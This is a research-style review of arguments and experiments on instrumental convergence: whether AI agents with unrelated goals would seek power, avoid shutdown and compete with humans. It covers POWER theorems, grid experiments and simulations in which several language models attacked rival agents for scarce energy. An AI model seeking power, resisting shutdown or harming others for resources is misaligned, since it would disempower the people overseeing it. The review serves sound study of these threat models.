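A different objection is that many possible goals give an agent no reason to seek resources at all. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the thesis on Sia, an imaginary superintelligence whose desires we know nothing about. He draws a random number for each possible world to represent how well it satisfies her. He assumes that every world has the same expected number, that numbers equally far above and below it are equally likely, and that how much she likes one world reveals nothing about how much she likes the rest.

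If Sia faces a single decision between two acts, she is then equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the acts are. She is no more likely to seize energy than to leave it alone, because for every set of desires that favours seizing it, an equally likely set favours leaving it. Some of these desires concern the act itself. For example, Sia might want to calculate the digits of π but not want to interrupt her work to collect more computers.

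Gallow also separates what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. He would find a billion dollars useful, but he values the time it would take to get it more than the money, so he doesn't try to become a billionaire. If Sia wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to gather resources would delay the milk. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent never faces this problem, because their model doesn't penalise delay.

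Gallow finds three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts whose results are predictable. In many simple decisions, she is more likely to preserve her present desires than to change them. And when she makes several choices in a row, she tends to prefer those that leave her more choices later. For example, she might be offered a different prize each day for ten days, with the game ending as soon as she accepts one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, she takes the first only one time in ten.

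Having more choices differs from having more resources, or even from staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Roulette opens up more possible choices, so the bias can favour it.

The four premises still hold given Gallow's results, but they apply to fewer agents than Omohundro and Bostrom suggested. The first premise assumes that each agent has a goal that more resources would serve, and many of Gallow's random desires are not like this, such as a desire not to own energy. His one-off decisions also leave out the main use of resources, which is to do something later. When Sia can make further choices, acquiring energy will often give her more of them, and the third bias then favours acquiring it.

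Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes. If one position allows everything another does and more, a randomly drawn agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it and may accept some risk to get there. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power could have this effect, though he admits that this is an idealisation, because real choices nearly always close off some possibilities while opening others.

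To compare positions that each allow something the other doesn't, we would need a more general ranking by power. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can predict what randomly drawn agents will prefer without further information about their goals. His proof compares two kinds of influence. With ten outcomes, for example, the first lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3 in 12 and leaves each of the others at 1 in 12.

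Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to nine of the ten outcomes and 0 to the tenth. Ruling out the bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 1, while raising the probability of a good one gives it only 0.92. An agent that assigns 1 to one outcome and 0 to the other nine has the opposite preference, because ruling out a bad outcome gives it an expected utility of 0.11 and raising the probability of the good one gives it 0.25. Ranking the two options by how much power they give therefore can't predict both agents' choices.

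If two agents differ in this way, they may want different kinds of influence. The easily pleased agent mainly wants protection from a few disasters, and the demanding one wants a better chance of a few rare successes, so a deal might give each what it wants. There is less room for such a deal as an agent approaches absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Absolute power includes every lesser kind, so almost any agent would find it attractive unless getting it meant giving up too much or the agent was already nearly content. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be much less predictive in a world with many strong agents, where none can hope for absolute power and seeking it is dangerous.

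### From wanting resources to taking them

Even if power is useful to almost every agent, agents may not take it from others. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims. The weakest is that certain things, such as resources, would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. The strongest is that they would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

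Two agents have a conflict of interest as long as the weakest claim holds for both of them and energy is scarce, even if neither tries to get more. They actively compete only if they pursue the energy, and catastrophe requires that they do so almost regardless of the effects on others.

Thorstad thinks the gaps between these claims are wide because agents have more than one goal. He could use more money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the law. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's terms, his concern for the bank's region outweighs what he could gain from robbing it, so their third theorem can't be used to predict what he will do. Whether an agent takes what others need therefore depends on how much it cares about them and how much it would gain. The gain could outweigh that concern in what Thorstad calls "rapid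 swamping", where an agent values some goal so strongly that achieving more of it outweighs even humanity's loss of power.

He argues that existing theorems do not show that AI systems will be like this, and focuses on one that Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. They compare different ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. Of the shuffles that favour one of two moves over the other, at least half favour the move that leaves more options open. Shutdown is a state with no exit, so most shuffles favour avoiding it. In an example with eight states and one highest reward, only one shuffle in eight gives that reward to shutdown.

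Thorstad first objects that avoiding shutdown is different from seizing resources. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others, but this is not part of their theorem.

He also shows that the result depends on how the options are counted. Designers could replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that agents will tend to enter it, so designers could make agents harmless simply by telling them about Dreamland. If that seems absurd because a sensible agent would regard all of Dreamland as much like being shut down, then counting states was already a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

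Finally, Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about any particular agent by shuffling rewards. A person who meets an old lady at a crossing could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the person's values among these four options would favour a crime, and adding more possible crimes would increase that proportion. But the person would be no more likely to commit one, because their values came from upbringing and moral learning rather than shuffling. Thorstad expects training to shape AI systems' values in a similar way, though imperfectly. In support, he reports that GPT-4o, an older language model, refused to consider giving people tumours to speed up a search for a cancer cure, but this is only weak evidence of how a system would act given the opportunity.

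These criticisms apply to predictions about agents whose goals we don't know. They don't affect the four premises when we know that two agents want the same scarce energy. They also don't show that agents trained by people will have compatible goals, since systems with slightly different training might each have moderate goals and still together want more than is available.

Tarsney also questions whether one agent's gain in power must be another's loss. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who all prefer the same toppings, but who would all agree if any one of them asked for something different. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, because one can be sure of getting its way only if the others cannot prevent it. He leaves open how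 rivalrous power is and when an agent that seeks power would also try to disempower others.

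## Tests of whether unrelated goals lead to competition

If the argument about scarce resources is right, two agents with unrelated goals should often get in each other's way. Researchers have tried to prove this for simple games and to measure it in small simulated worlds. Others have given learning agents or language models too little food and recorded how they treat each other, but those experiments mostly vary the food supply rather than the agents' goals.

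### POWER for one agent and for several

POWER measures an agent's ability to achieve a wide range of goals. In the simplest version, the agent takes a single action, and we draw its reward function r at random. Then

POWER = E[max r(a)],

where the maximum is over the available actions a, and E is the average over the reward functions we might draw. In other words, we draw a goal, find the best action for it, note the reward and average over many draws. If each action's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, an agent with n actions has a POWER of n/(n + 1). That is 0.5 with one action, 0.67 with two and 0.9 with nine.

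Turner and colleagues used this measure in their theorems about single agents, although Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* challenges the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. With several agents, the measure must account for what the others do. *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner, posting on LessWrong as midco and TurnTrout, 2021) gives the example of a team project. You can achieve most if your teammates carry out all your instructions and least if they sabotage your work, but they usually have aims of their own and do neither.

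Stavrianos and Turner therefore hold the other players' behaviour fixed and ask how well one player could do in response. Each player first learns its own goal, which game theorists call its type. A strategy σ is a rule that picks an action for each type, possibly at random. The POWER of player i is then

POWER(i, σ) = E[max fᵢ(tᵢ, aᵢ, σ₋ᵢ)],

where fᵢ is the average reward that player i would get from action aᵢ if its type is tᵢ and the others follow their strategies σ₋ᵢ. The maximum is over the player's own actions and the average is over its possible types. The player's own strategy does not appear in the formula, so playing better doesn't raise its POWER. It can only change the POWER of the others.

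Consider a game of matching pennies in which the winner gains 1 and the loser loses 1. Each player has only one possible goal, so calculating POWER doesn't require averaging over goals. If the other player always shows heads, the player who wants the coins to match can win every time and has a POWER of 1. If the other player chooses heads or tails at random with equal probability, the matching player breaks even on average whatever it does, and its POWER is 0.

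### Why POWER becomes scarce in a constant-sum game

Stavrianos and Turner proved that if the players' rewards always add up to a constant c, their POWER adds up to at least c. They also proved that the total equals c exactly when the players are at a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'.

1. Whatever a player's goal is, its best action earns at least as much on average as the strategy it actually follows, because an average cannot exceed a maximum.
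2. If we average over the player's possible goals, its POWER is therefore at least the reward it expects from its strategy.
3. If we add up all the players, their total POWER is at least their total expected reward. That total is c, because the rewards add up to c however the game turns out.
4. The two totals are equal only if no player's POWER exceeds its expected reward. Every player must then already be choosing a best action for each goal it might have, which is what a Nash equilibrium means in these games.

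In matching pennies, the two players' payoffs always sum to 0. Suppose both players always show heads. The matching player gets 1 and cannot do better. The other gets −1, but would get 1 by switching to tails. Each has a POWER of 1, so their POWER sums to 2, even though only one of them can win. If both show heads 75% of the time, each could earn 0.5 with its best reply, and the sum is 1. If both show heads half the time, which is the game's only equilibrium, neither can gain by changing its strategy, and the sum is 0.

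Total POWER is above the constant when a player is making a mistake, because that player could correct it and the opponent could exploit it. Once nobody makes mistakes, one player can gain POWER only if another loses it. Stavrianos and Turner call this "power-scarcity" and suggest that it fits Turner's expectation that agents will not fight over resources until they are advanced enough.

The theorem does not apply to unrelated goals, however. It covers constant-sum games, the extreme case of opposed interests, in which the players' rewards always add up to c. If one player's goal changed while the others' stayed the same, the sum would change for some outcome. Independent goals can therefore satisfy the condition only if each player has just one possible goal. Stavrianos and Turner suspect that when all players have identical rewards, each can have as much POWER as if it chose everyone's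 actions. They conjecture that POWER becomes scarcer as goals move from identical towards opposed. Stavrianos expected an AI with goals unrelated to human goals to have an incentive to compete with people for POWER.

In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Adam Shimi objected that the result was obvious, because not everyone can win a constant-sum game, so when one player improves, the others are less able to get what they want. Turner replied that he had expected the sum of POWER to stay constant however the players behaved, and that Stavrianos's theorem had surprised him. He also valued having a proof that used the same notion of POWER as the single-agent results. Shimi then realised that he had misread POWER as a player's chance of winning, when it measures how well the player could do if everyone else carried on as before, and he became somewhat more positive about the work.

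Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, thought it odd that the players collectively have more POWER when they all play badly. Two beginners at chess may each have a strategy that would beat the other, but that doesn't make them better off as a pair. He proposed measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner thought this would be misleading because it would make a quantity that varies look constant. In matching pennies, each player's share would be one half when both always show heads, which hides that either could win every game if the other did not react.

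### Putting a number on how aligned two players are

To extend the theorem to players whose goals are neither opposed nor identical, we would need a number that places any pair of players between those extremes. The forum post on attainable utility, introduced earlier, proposes taking the highest total reward the players could reach together and subtracting the total they would have if each got its own best outcome. The result is zero if a single outcome is best for everyone, and negative otherwise.

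In matching pennies, the total is always 0 and each player's best outcome is worth 1, so the score is 0 − 2 = −2. In the post's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 4 between them, and each could get 3 by exploiting the other, so the score is 4 − 6 = −2. The two games get the same score, although cooperation can benefit both players only in the prisoner's dilemma. The post attributes this to an arbitrary choice of payoffs. But then rescaling the payoffs changes the comparison, as does adding an unlikely jackpot to one of the games.

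Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in AI alignment theory, proposed a measure that avoids the problem of scale. To find how aligned player B is with player A, we take the utility A can expect given what both players are doing, and compare it with the worst and best results B could have given A by acting differently:

alignment of B with A = (A's result − worst result) / (best result − worst result).

For example, suppose the stamp maker can leave the paperclip maker anything from 20 to 80 units of energy, and leaves it 35. If the paperclip maker's utility is proportional to energy, the stamp maker's score is (35 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.25. Multiplying all the paperclip maker's utilities by 1,000 wouldn't change the score. Under this measure, one player can also be aligned with the other without the reverse being true. If one player in a prisoner's dilemma cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator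 scores 1 and the defector scores 0.

A critic replied that this measures how well B's action suits A, but the original question was how well their goals fit together. If the stamp maker left 80 units by accident, it would score 1. Kosoy responds by assuming that B does whatever is best for itself, so the score depends on B's goals too. But in the equilibrium of matching pennies, A gets the same result whatever B does, so the formula divides zero by zero. Kosoy suggests letting B choose after seeing A's move. B then always wins, and its alignment with A is 0, as expected.

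Even with this assumption, the score depends on the players' strength as well as their goals. Suppose an AI could take something worth 10 to its owner and only 2 to the AI. If the AI can take it safely, it does so and scores 0. If the owner can retaliate, the AI may leave it alone and score 1, although its goals haven't changed. We therefore can't use the score to distinguish an agent that shares our values from one that we can deter.

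The correlation between the players' utilities would avoid this problem, but it can be high even when the players disagree about the outcomes that matter most. Suppose a person scores 100 outcomes from 1 to 100, and an AI gives them the same scores, except that it gives the person's worst outcome 101. The correlation between their scores is 0.94, but the AI's favourite outcome is the person's worst.

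### Independent goals on a three-by-three grid

Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, used correlations despite this weakness because they wanted to compare the correlation between two agents' rewards with the correlation between their POWERs. The first shows whether the agents want the same outcomes, and the second shows whether positions useful to one are also useful to the other. If scarcity of options makes unrelated goals compete, the POWER correlation should be negative even when the reward correlation is zero.

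In an earlier part of the same series, one agent represents a human and the other a powerful AI. Each stands on a cell of a three-by-three grid, and they can share a cell, so there are 9 × 9 = 81 joint states. At each step, each agent moves or stays put. Each agent's reward for each joint state is a random number between 0 and 1.

The human learns first, while the AI moves at random as if it were part of the environment. The experimenters then fix the human's policy, and the AI learns the best policy for its own rewards against it. They repeat this for many pairs of reward functions and calculate how much reward each agent can expect, on average, from each joint state. This order reflects the assumption that a powerful AI would learn so much faster than people that their behavior would seem fixed.

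When both agents always have identical rewards, their POWERs are identical too. The human does well when it stands in the centre, where it has the most moves available, but it does slightly better when the AI stands there instead, because the AI makes better use of those moves. The human's POWER is 0.921 with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner, and 0.914 with the positions reversed.

When the rewards are independent, the human has the most POWER if it is in the centre and the AI is in a corner. It has less if the AI is in the centre too. The AI also has the most POWER in the centre, but the human's position hardly affects it, probably because the AI can exploit the human's fixed policy from almost anywhere. Across the 81 joint states, the correlation between the human's POWER and the AI's is about −0.5. Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default" because the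 agents' interests in their positions are opposed even though their goals are not.

Of these experiments, this one most directly measures how unrelated goals affect two agents, but the result depends on how the rewards work. Each agent's rewards depend on both agents' positions, so when the AI moves to another cell, the human faces a completely different set of rewards even if it stays where it is. If each agent's rewards depended only on its own cell, and the two could still pass through each other, the AI could not affect the human. Each agent's POWER would then depend only on its own position, and the correlation across the 81 joint states would be exactly zero. The agents compete because their goals, though independent, are not separable.

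The experimenters also tested how similar the goals must be to remove the competition. The POWER correlation rises to zero when the reward correlation is about 0.2. They produced that reward correlation by giving the AI exactly the human's rewards 20% of the time and completely unrelated rewards the other 80%, so a position's POWER is a weighted average of its values in those two cases, with weights of 0.2 and 0.8. The threshold could be different for an AI that gave the human's rewards a small weight in every goal, and the experimenters warn that the shape of the curve relating the two correlations depends strongly on how they mixed the rewards.

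### A maze in which one agent can block the other

In the third part of the series, Harris and Suo moved the agents to a maze with 31 cells and 961 joint states, and kept the agents' goals independent. They also varied how far ahead the agents planned. With a discount factor of 0.1, each step of delay cuts a reward's value by 90%, so the agents plan little beyond their next move. With a factor of 0.99, they plan about a hundred steps ahead.

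They then added a rule that the agents cannot occupy the same cell, which leaves 930 joint states and lets one agent block the other's path. The rule has opposite effects on agents with short and long horizons.

| Planning horizon | POWER correlation if agents can share a cell | POWER correlation if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Short (discount factor 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Long (discount factor 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

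Short-sighted agents mostly lose moves when they stand next to each other, so both have more POWER when they keep apart. This shared interest makes the correlation less negative. A far-sighted AI can use the rule against the human. The AI has its highest POWER when the human is inside a dead-end corridor in the maze and the AI is close enough to trap it there. The human has much less POWER in those positions. Harris and Suo noticed that this advantage appeared quite suddenly once the discount factor rose above about 0.9, and that below this level the AI did not seem to benefit from positions near the corridor.

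The correlation of −0.54 means that the agents' interests in positions tend to be opposed, but it doesn't measure how much either agent loses, and the losses can be small. In one comparison between short-sighted agents that can share a cell, the human stays in the same place while the AI stands either in a corridor or at a junction, where it has more moves. The human's POWER is 0.680 when the AI is in the corridor and 0.653 when it is at the junction, a loss of about 4%.

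The experiments also leave out most of what people would do in response to a powerful AI. The human learns as if the AI didn't exist and never adapts to it, while the AI knows the human's policy completely. Harris acknowledges that the model is of little use for understanding agents that lack information about each other. He also thinks the model describes the long-run limit better than the period when people and AI systems have similar abilities.

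Harris and Suo present their results as proof that such competition can happen, not as an estimate of how often it does. They ran hundreds of experiments but have published only a few in detail. They also treat reward functions as goals, which is open to Turner's objection that a reward need not become a system's goal. Turner repeats this objection in a note on a later copy of Stavrianos's post.

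### Learning agents that compete for apples

Before this work on POWER, researchers at DeepMind had studied what two learning agents do when food becomes scarce. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) introduced a game called Gathering, in which two agents move around a grid and get one point for each apple they collect. Apples grow back after a set time. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, so the only reason to fire at the other agent is to have the apples to oneself.

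Leibo and colleagues varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a hit removed an agent from the game. They trained agents for 40 million steps in each version and measured how often the agents fired. The agents learned to fire more often when apples were scarcer or a hit removed the rival for longer. Where training changed the rate of firing, it almost always increased it.

They then matched agents trained when apples were plentiful against agents trained when apples were scarce. The results formed a prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent does better by being aggressive whatever the other does, but both do worse if both are aggressive than if neither is. The aggression was therefore a wasteful conflict as well as a conflict of interest, since agents can't collect apples while they are firing or out of the game.

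The experiment varied scarcity and the rewards of aggression, but not the agents' goals. Each agent's goal was to collect as many apples as possible for itself, and this indexical goal made them rivals from the start. A second game in the paper, Wolfpack, gave the agents a partly shared goal. Two wolves hunt the same prey, and when one catches it, both are rewarded if the other is nearby. The agents hunted together more often when the shared reward was larger or when they could be farther apart and still earn it.

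A later experiment, the Apple–Pear game in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018), gave agents different tastes. One agent gets 1 point for an apple and 0.5 for a pear, and the other gets the reverse. If there are ten of each fruit and moving loses no points, both agents score 10 when each takes only its favourite, and 7.5 when each takes half of both kinds. But an agent that takes everything scores 15, so their interests still conflict. If both valued every fruit at 1 point, an equal split would give each of them 10, and an agent that took everything would score 20. Different tastes therefore halve the gain from taking the other's share, from 10 points to 5.

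### Language models that share a common stock

Unlike Leibo's agents, which began with no knowledge and learned only from their rewards, language models start with a great deal of knowledge about how people share things. Researchers also usually describe the situation to them in words. In GovSim, a set of simulations that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, a group of language models harvests a renewable resource. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups failed to preserve it.

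This can happen even though everyone wants the stock to last. Suppose five agents share a lake with 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to a limit of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, 50 remain and grow back to 100, so they can continue forever. If each takes 15, only 25 remain, and the stock recovers only to 50. If they then try to take another 75 tonnes, they empty the lake before the end of the second month. Each agent would gain by taking more than its share while the others held back, but all lose if everyone does so.

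*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) repeated and extended GovSim with groups of five that mixed stronger and weaker models. In one mixed group, the GPT-4o-mini agents took so much in the first harvest that the resource collapsed. The stronger models proposed more sustainable plans, mostly kept to them, and took less than their share when needed to prevent a collapse. Some of the failures therefore seem to come from poor planning, because an agent that understood the consequences would not want to destroy a resource it depends on.

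The study also tested a reversed version in which the agents shared a task nobody wanted, clearing away rubbish. All the models except two small ones, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-0.5B, kept cooperating for the full twelve months. The agents' interests still conflicted, since each would have preferred the others to do the work. The study suggests that the models may have learned from human culture that people take turns with household chores.

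Neither version tested unrelated goals. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) came closer by varying both scarcity and the agents' attitudes. It compared groups instructed to be altruistic, groups instructed to be selfish and evenly mixed groups, in both harsh and rich environments. In the harsh environment, smaller models used up the stock early, whatever their instructions. The effect of starting with more altruists differed between larger and smaller models. Telling an agent to be altruistic may not help much if it cannot work out how much it can safely take.

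### Language models that may run out of energy

Other simulations make the agents' survival depend on a scarce resource. They have a rough parallel in human psychology. *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) notes that scarcity often leads people to behave selfishly, while abundance may encourage either cooperation or greed.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, spend energy as they act and die when it runs out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or attack another agent, killing it and taking its energy. The instructions describe the world and the available actions but don't tell the agents to survive.

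In one test, two agents start next to each other with 20 units of energy each, and no more is available. An agent that stays still uses one unit per step, so it can live for 20 steps, or about 40 if it takes the other's energy at the start. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared energy in 83% of trials.

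Masumori and Ikegami summarise this as attack rates of over 80% in the strongest models. But only GPT-4o exceeded 50%, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked. Their reported averages and spreads are consistent with six trials for each model and set of instructions, so 83% would be five trials out of six. All eight models faced the same scarcity, so their differences must come from how they were built and trained, or from chance.

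The wording of the instructions also mattered. When they presented the situation as a game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still attacked half the time. If there were six trials in each condition, a difference as large as GPT-4o's would appear by chance about 8% of the time. The tests all used the same extreme level of scarcity, so on their own they don't measure how much scarcity contributed to the attacks. In a separate simulation with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared energy often and attacked occasionally.

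*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) varied scarcity directly. It placed 16 agents on a nine-by-nine grid, kept the number of places to gather resources constant, and changed the upkeep, the amount of resources each agent had to use up to stay alive. The table shows the results, with attacks per turn calculated from the totals.

| Upkeep | Turns the game lasted | Trades | Attacks | Attacks per turn | Survivors |
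|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (first run) | 60 | 11 | 76 | 1.3 | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 60 | 12 | 85 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 63 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 5 | 60 | 29 | 61 | 1.0 | 2 |
| 6 | 58 | 16 | 39 | 0.7 | 1 |
| 7 | 20 | 8 | 19 | 1.0 | 1 |

Attacks were most frequent when upkeep was lowest. But agents die sooner when upkeep is high, leaving fewer to attack or be attacked, so this doesn't show that scarcity makes agents peaceful. The paper's title refers to the idea that moderate pressure brings out the best performance. Trade was highest at an upkeep of 5, but that peak comes from one run. In another set of runs, with an upkeep of 15, the game lasted only five turns. The agents spent about two-thirds of their actions moving in search of resources and did not trade.

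Scarcity had mixed effects on paid work too. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents spend energy to act and earn it by doing jobs, in either a competitive or a cooperative setting. When the experimenters cut the number of jobs from 12 to 6 per round, the larger models stayed active for fewer rounds on average, but three small models remained active throughout. Two agents became more efficient in the cooperative setting, earning about 1.3 units for every unit they spent. The paper cautiously suggests that a shorter list of jobs made it easier to find the good ones. If so, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of scarcity, because the cut also made choosing easier.

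Some language models also compete less than standard game theory predicts. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested them in a game about sharing network capacity and in Cournot competition, where firms decide how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. When the instructions described several rounds and made clear that one player's gain need not be another's loss, the agents tended to cooperate instead of playing the Nash equilibrium. As with the attacks in Masumori and Ikegami's tests, the results depended on the wording and the model.

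In a Cournot game, firms cooperate by producing less and keeping the price high. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 100 minus their total output. At the Nash equilibrium, each produces about 33 units, the price is about 33 and each earns about 1,111. If they cooperate, each produces 25 units, the price rises to 50 and each earns 1,250. This softens the conflict between the firms, but their customers pay 50% more per unit and get fewer units.

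## How much protection partly shared values give

The firms in a Cournot game and their customers both gain from production, yet the customers do worse when the firms get what they want. Likewise, a much stronger agent could share most of a weaker agent's values and still leave it badly off. The result depends less on how many values the two agents share than on whether gains in the shared values can compensate the weaker agent for losses in the others.

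### What happens to the values an optimiser ignores

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person and a robot that shares only some of the person's values. Each state of the world is described by L numbers, one for each attribute the person values. The person's utility rises with every attribute. The robot's utility depends on only J of them, where J is less than L, and rises with each of those. Each attribute has a minimum value, and all of them draw on a shared budget, which limits the states the robot can bring about.

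They proved that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute it ignores is at its minimum. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute it counts, and score higher, so it would not have settled there. The proof assumes that utility and resource use change without sudden jumps, and that the robot keeps going until it can't improve its score. It also assumes that the attributes draw on the same limited resources. If maintaining an ignored attribute used none of them, the robot would gain nothing by reducing it.

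In the paper's example, the operators of a website want advertising revenue, worthwhile engagement, varied content and a healthy community. Their utility is the sum of the scores for these four goals, and the squares of the scores can total at most 100. They build a recommender system that counts only revenue and engagement, partly because community health is hard to measure.

Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and the other two scores at 7 each, a total of 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement together, the total climbs to 20, when all four scores are 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0. The operators benefit at first because the system improves what they had most neglected, but it continues long after they would want it to stop.

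Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also worked out when such losses have no limit. This can happen if moving far enough from the present state in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. Then, however low a level of utility we name, the robot will push the person down to it or below if at least one ignored attribute has a low enough minimum.

Diminishing returns are one way to meet the first condition. Suppose utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and no attribute ever becomes almost free. Suppose also that each further unit of the budget spent on an attribute adds less utility, eventually next to none. The robot then keeps adding to attributes the person already has plenty of, while the ones it ignores keep getting worse.

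### The same overlap with opposite results

As an illustration, not a published result, suppose 100 units of a resource must be divided among ten features of the world, and no feature can get less than zero. A weaker agent values all ten features. A stronger agent values only nine of them and decides the division. It maximises the sum of the square roots of the nine amounts, so it gives about 11.1 units to each of the nine and nothing to the tenth.

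If the weaker agent's utility is the sum of the square roots of the ten amounts, its best division is 10 units for each feature, which is worth 31.6. The stronger agent's choice is worth 30.0, about 95% of that. But if the weaker agent's utility is the product of the ten amounts, the same equal division is worth 10 billion, and the stronger agent's choice is worth zero because it gives one feature nothing.

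In the first case, the extra units for the nine shared features nearly make up for losing the tenth, but in the second, nothing can replace it. Some human needs are irreplaceable in the same way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recall the story of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and starved because his food did too.

The stronger agent might also care about the tenth feature, but less than it cares about the others. The table shows what happens if its utility function multiplies the square root for the tenth feature by a weight between 0 and 1.

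| Weight the stronger agent gives the tenth feature | Units the tenth feature gets | Share of its maximum the weaker agent keeps (sum of square roots) | Share it keeps (product) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 96% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 99% | 55% |
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% |

A little concern hardly helps the agent that adds square roots, because it was almost satisfied already, but the agent that multiplies needs much more.

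Counting shared features can also overstate how well the weaker agent is protected. Suppose the stronger agent values all ten features but adds up the amounts, with a slightly higher weight on one feature. It puts all 100 units into that feature. The weaker agent, which adds the square roots of the amounts, gets a utility of 10, about 32% of its maximum, even though both agents value the same ten features.

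The weaker agent might still welcome a stronger one that values only nine of the features. If it could use only 50 units on its own, it would spread them evenly and get 22.4 from the sum of square roots, compared with 30.0 from the stronger agent's choice. So whether partly shared values protect an agent also depends on what it would have had otherwise.

### Restraint and correction

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to limit the damage, one of which is to make the robot leave the attributes it ignores unchanged. If the robot values the remaining attributes as the person does, any gain for the robot is then also a gain for the person.

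In the ten-feature example, suppose each feature starts with 5 units and the other 50 are unclaimed. If the stronger agent has to leave the tenth feature at 5, it divides the remaining 95 units among the other nine. The utility of the agent that multiplies then rises from 0.1% of its maximum to 81%, instead of falling to zero. But the stronger agent must know which features to leave alone, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that this is difficult when the list of things that matter is long and partly unknown.

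The other method is to let the person change the robot's goal at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot might wreck an ignored attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, since the person would have to switch it off immediately. But if the robot never wastes resources, the person can tell it to count the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resources. Small enough changes then make the person better off, and the person can revise the goal before the robot goes too far. Combining the two methods eventually leads to the best possible state, if the person's utility and the resource requirements are suitably smooth and show diminishing returns.

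Both methods need the weaker party to have some control over the stronger one, as people might have over a robot they built. An agent facing an independent rival can't edit the rival's goals. It may be able to set limits through threats or agreements, but then its protection comes partly from its own power and not only from the values they share.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

Similar agents often agree about ordinary outcomes but disagree about extreme ones. Goodhart's law describes a related problem, which is that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. Exam results usually reflect what students know, but students under enough pressure may cheat, which raises their marks without teaching them anything.

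Skalse and colleagues' theorem showed that different reward functions almost always rank some policies differently, but not that an optimiser would choose those policies. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically how an optimiser comes to choose them. They plot policies by how often each leads to each action in each situation. The possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and every reward function again has one direction of fastest increase. The angle between two functions' directions measures how much the functions differ. At 0° they rank all policies in the same order, and at 180° in opposite orders.

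If the angle is less than 90°, an agent that starts inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises its own reward fastest also raises the other agent's reward. When it reaches a face, it slides along that face in the direction that still raises its own reward fastest, which may lower the other's. With each new face, its own reward rises more slowly and the other's becomes more likely to fall.

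For example, suppose a planner can build up to 10 hectares of park and up to 10 kilometres of road, starting from nothing. The planner gives each plan 2 points per hectare of park and 1 per kilometre of road. A resident also gives 2 points per hectare but subtracts 1 per kilometre. The angle between their directions is about 53°. If all plans are equally likely, the correlation between their scores is 0.6.

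The planner takes the steepest route by adding two hectares of park for every kilometre of road. The resident's score rises to 15 by the time the park reaches its full size. After that the planner can add only roads, and the resident's score falls to 10 by the time all 10 kilometres are built. The resident would have scored 20 with the whole park and no roads. The correlation describes typical plans, but the planner is looking for the plan that maximises its own score.

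Karwowski and colleagues tested how often such reversals happen in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They mixed each true reward function with an unrelated one in various proportions, then optimised the mixtures with increasing intensity. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. Reversals were less likely when the angle was smaller, and less severe when the agents didn't plan far ahead. Even without a reversal, the true reward may have ended well below its maximum.

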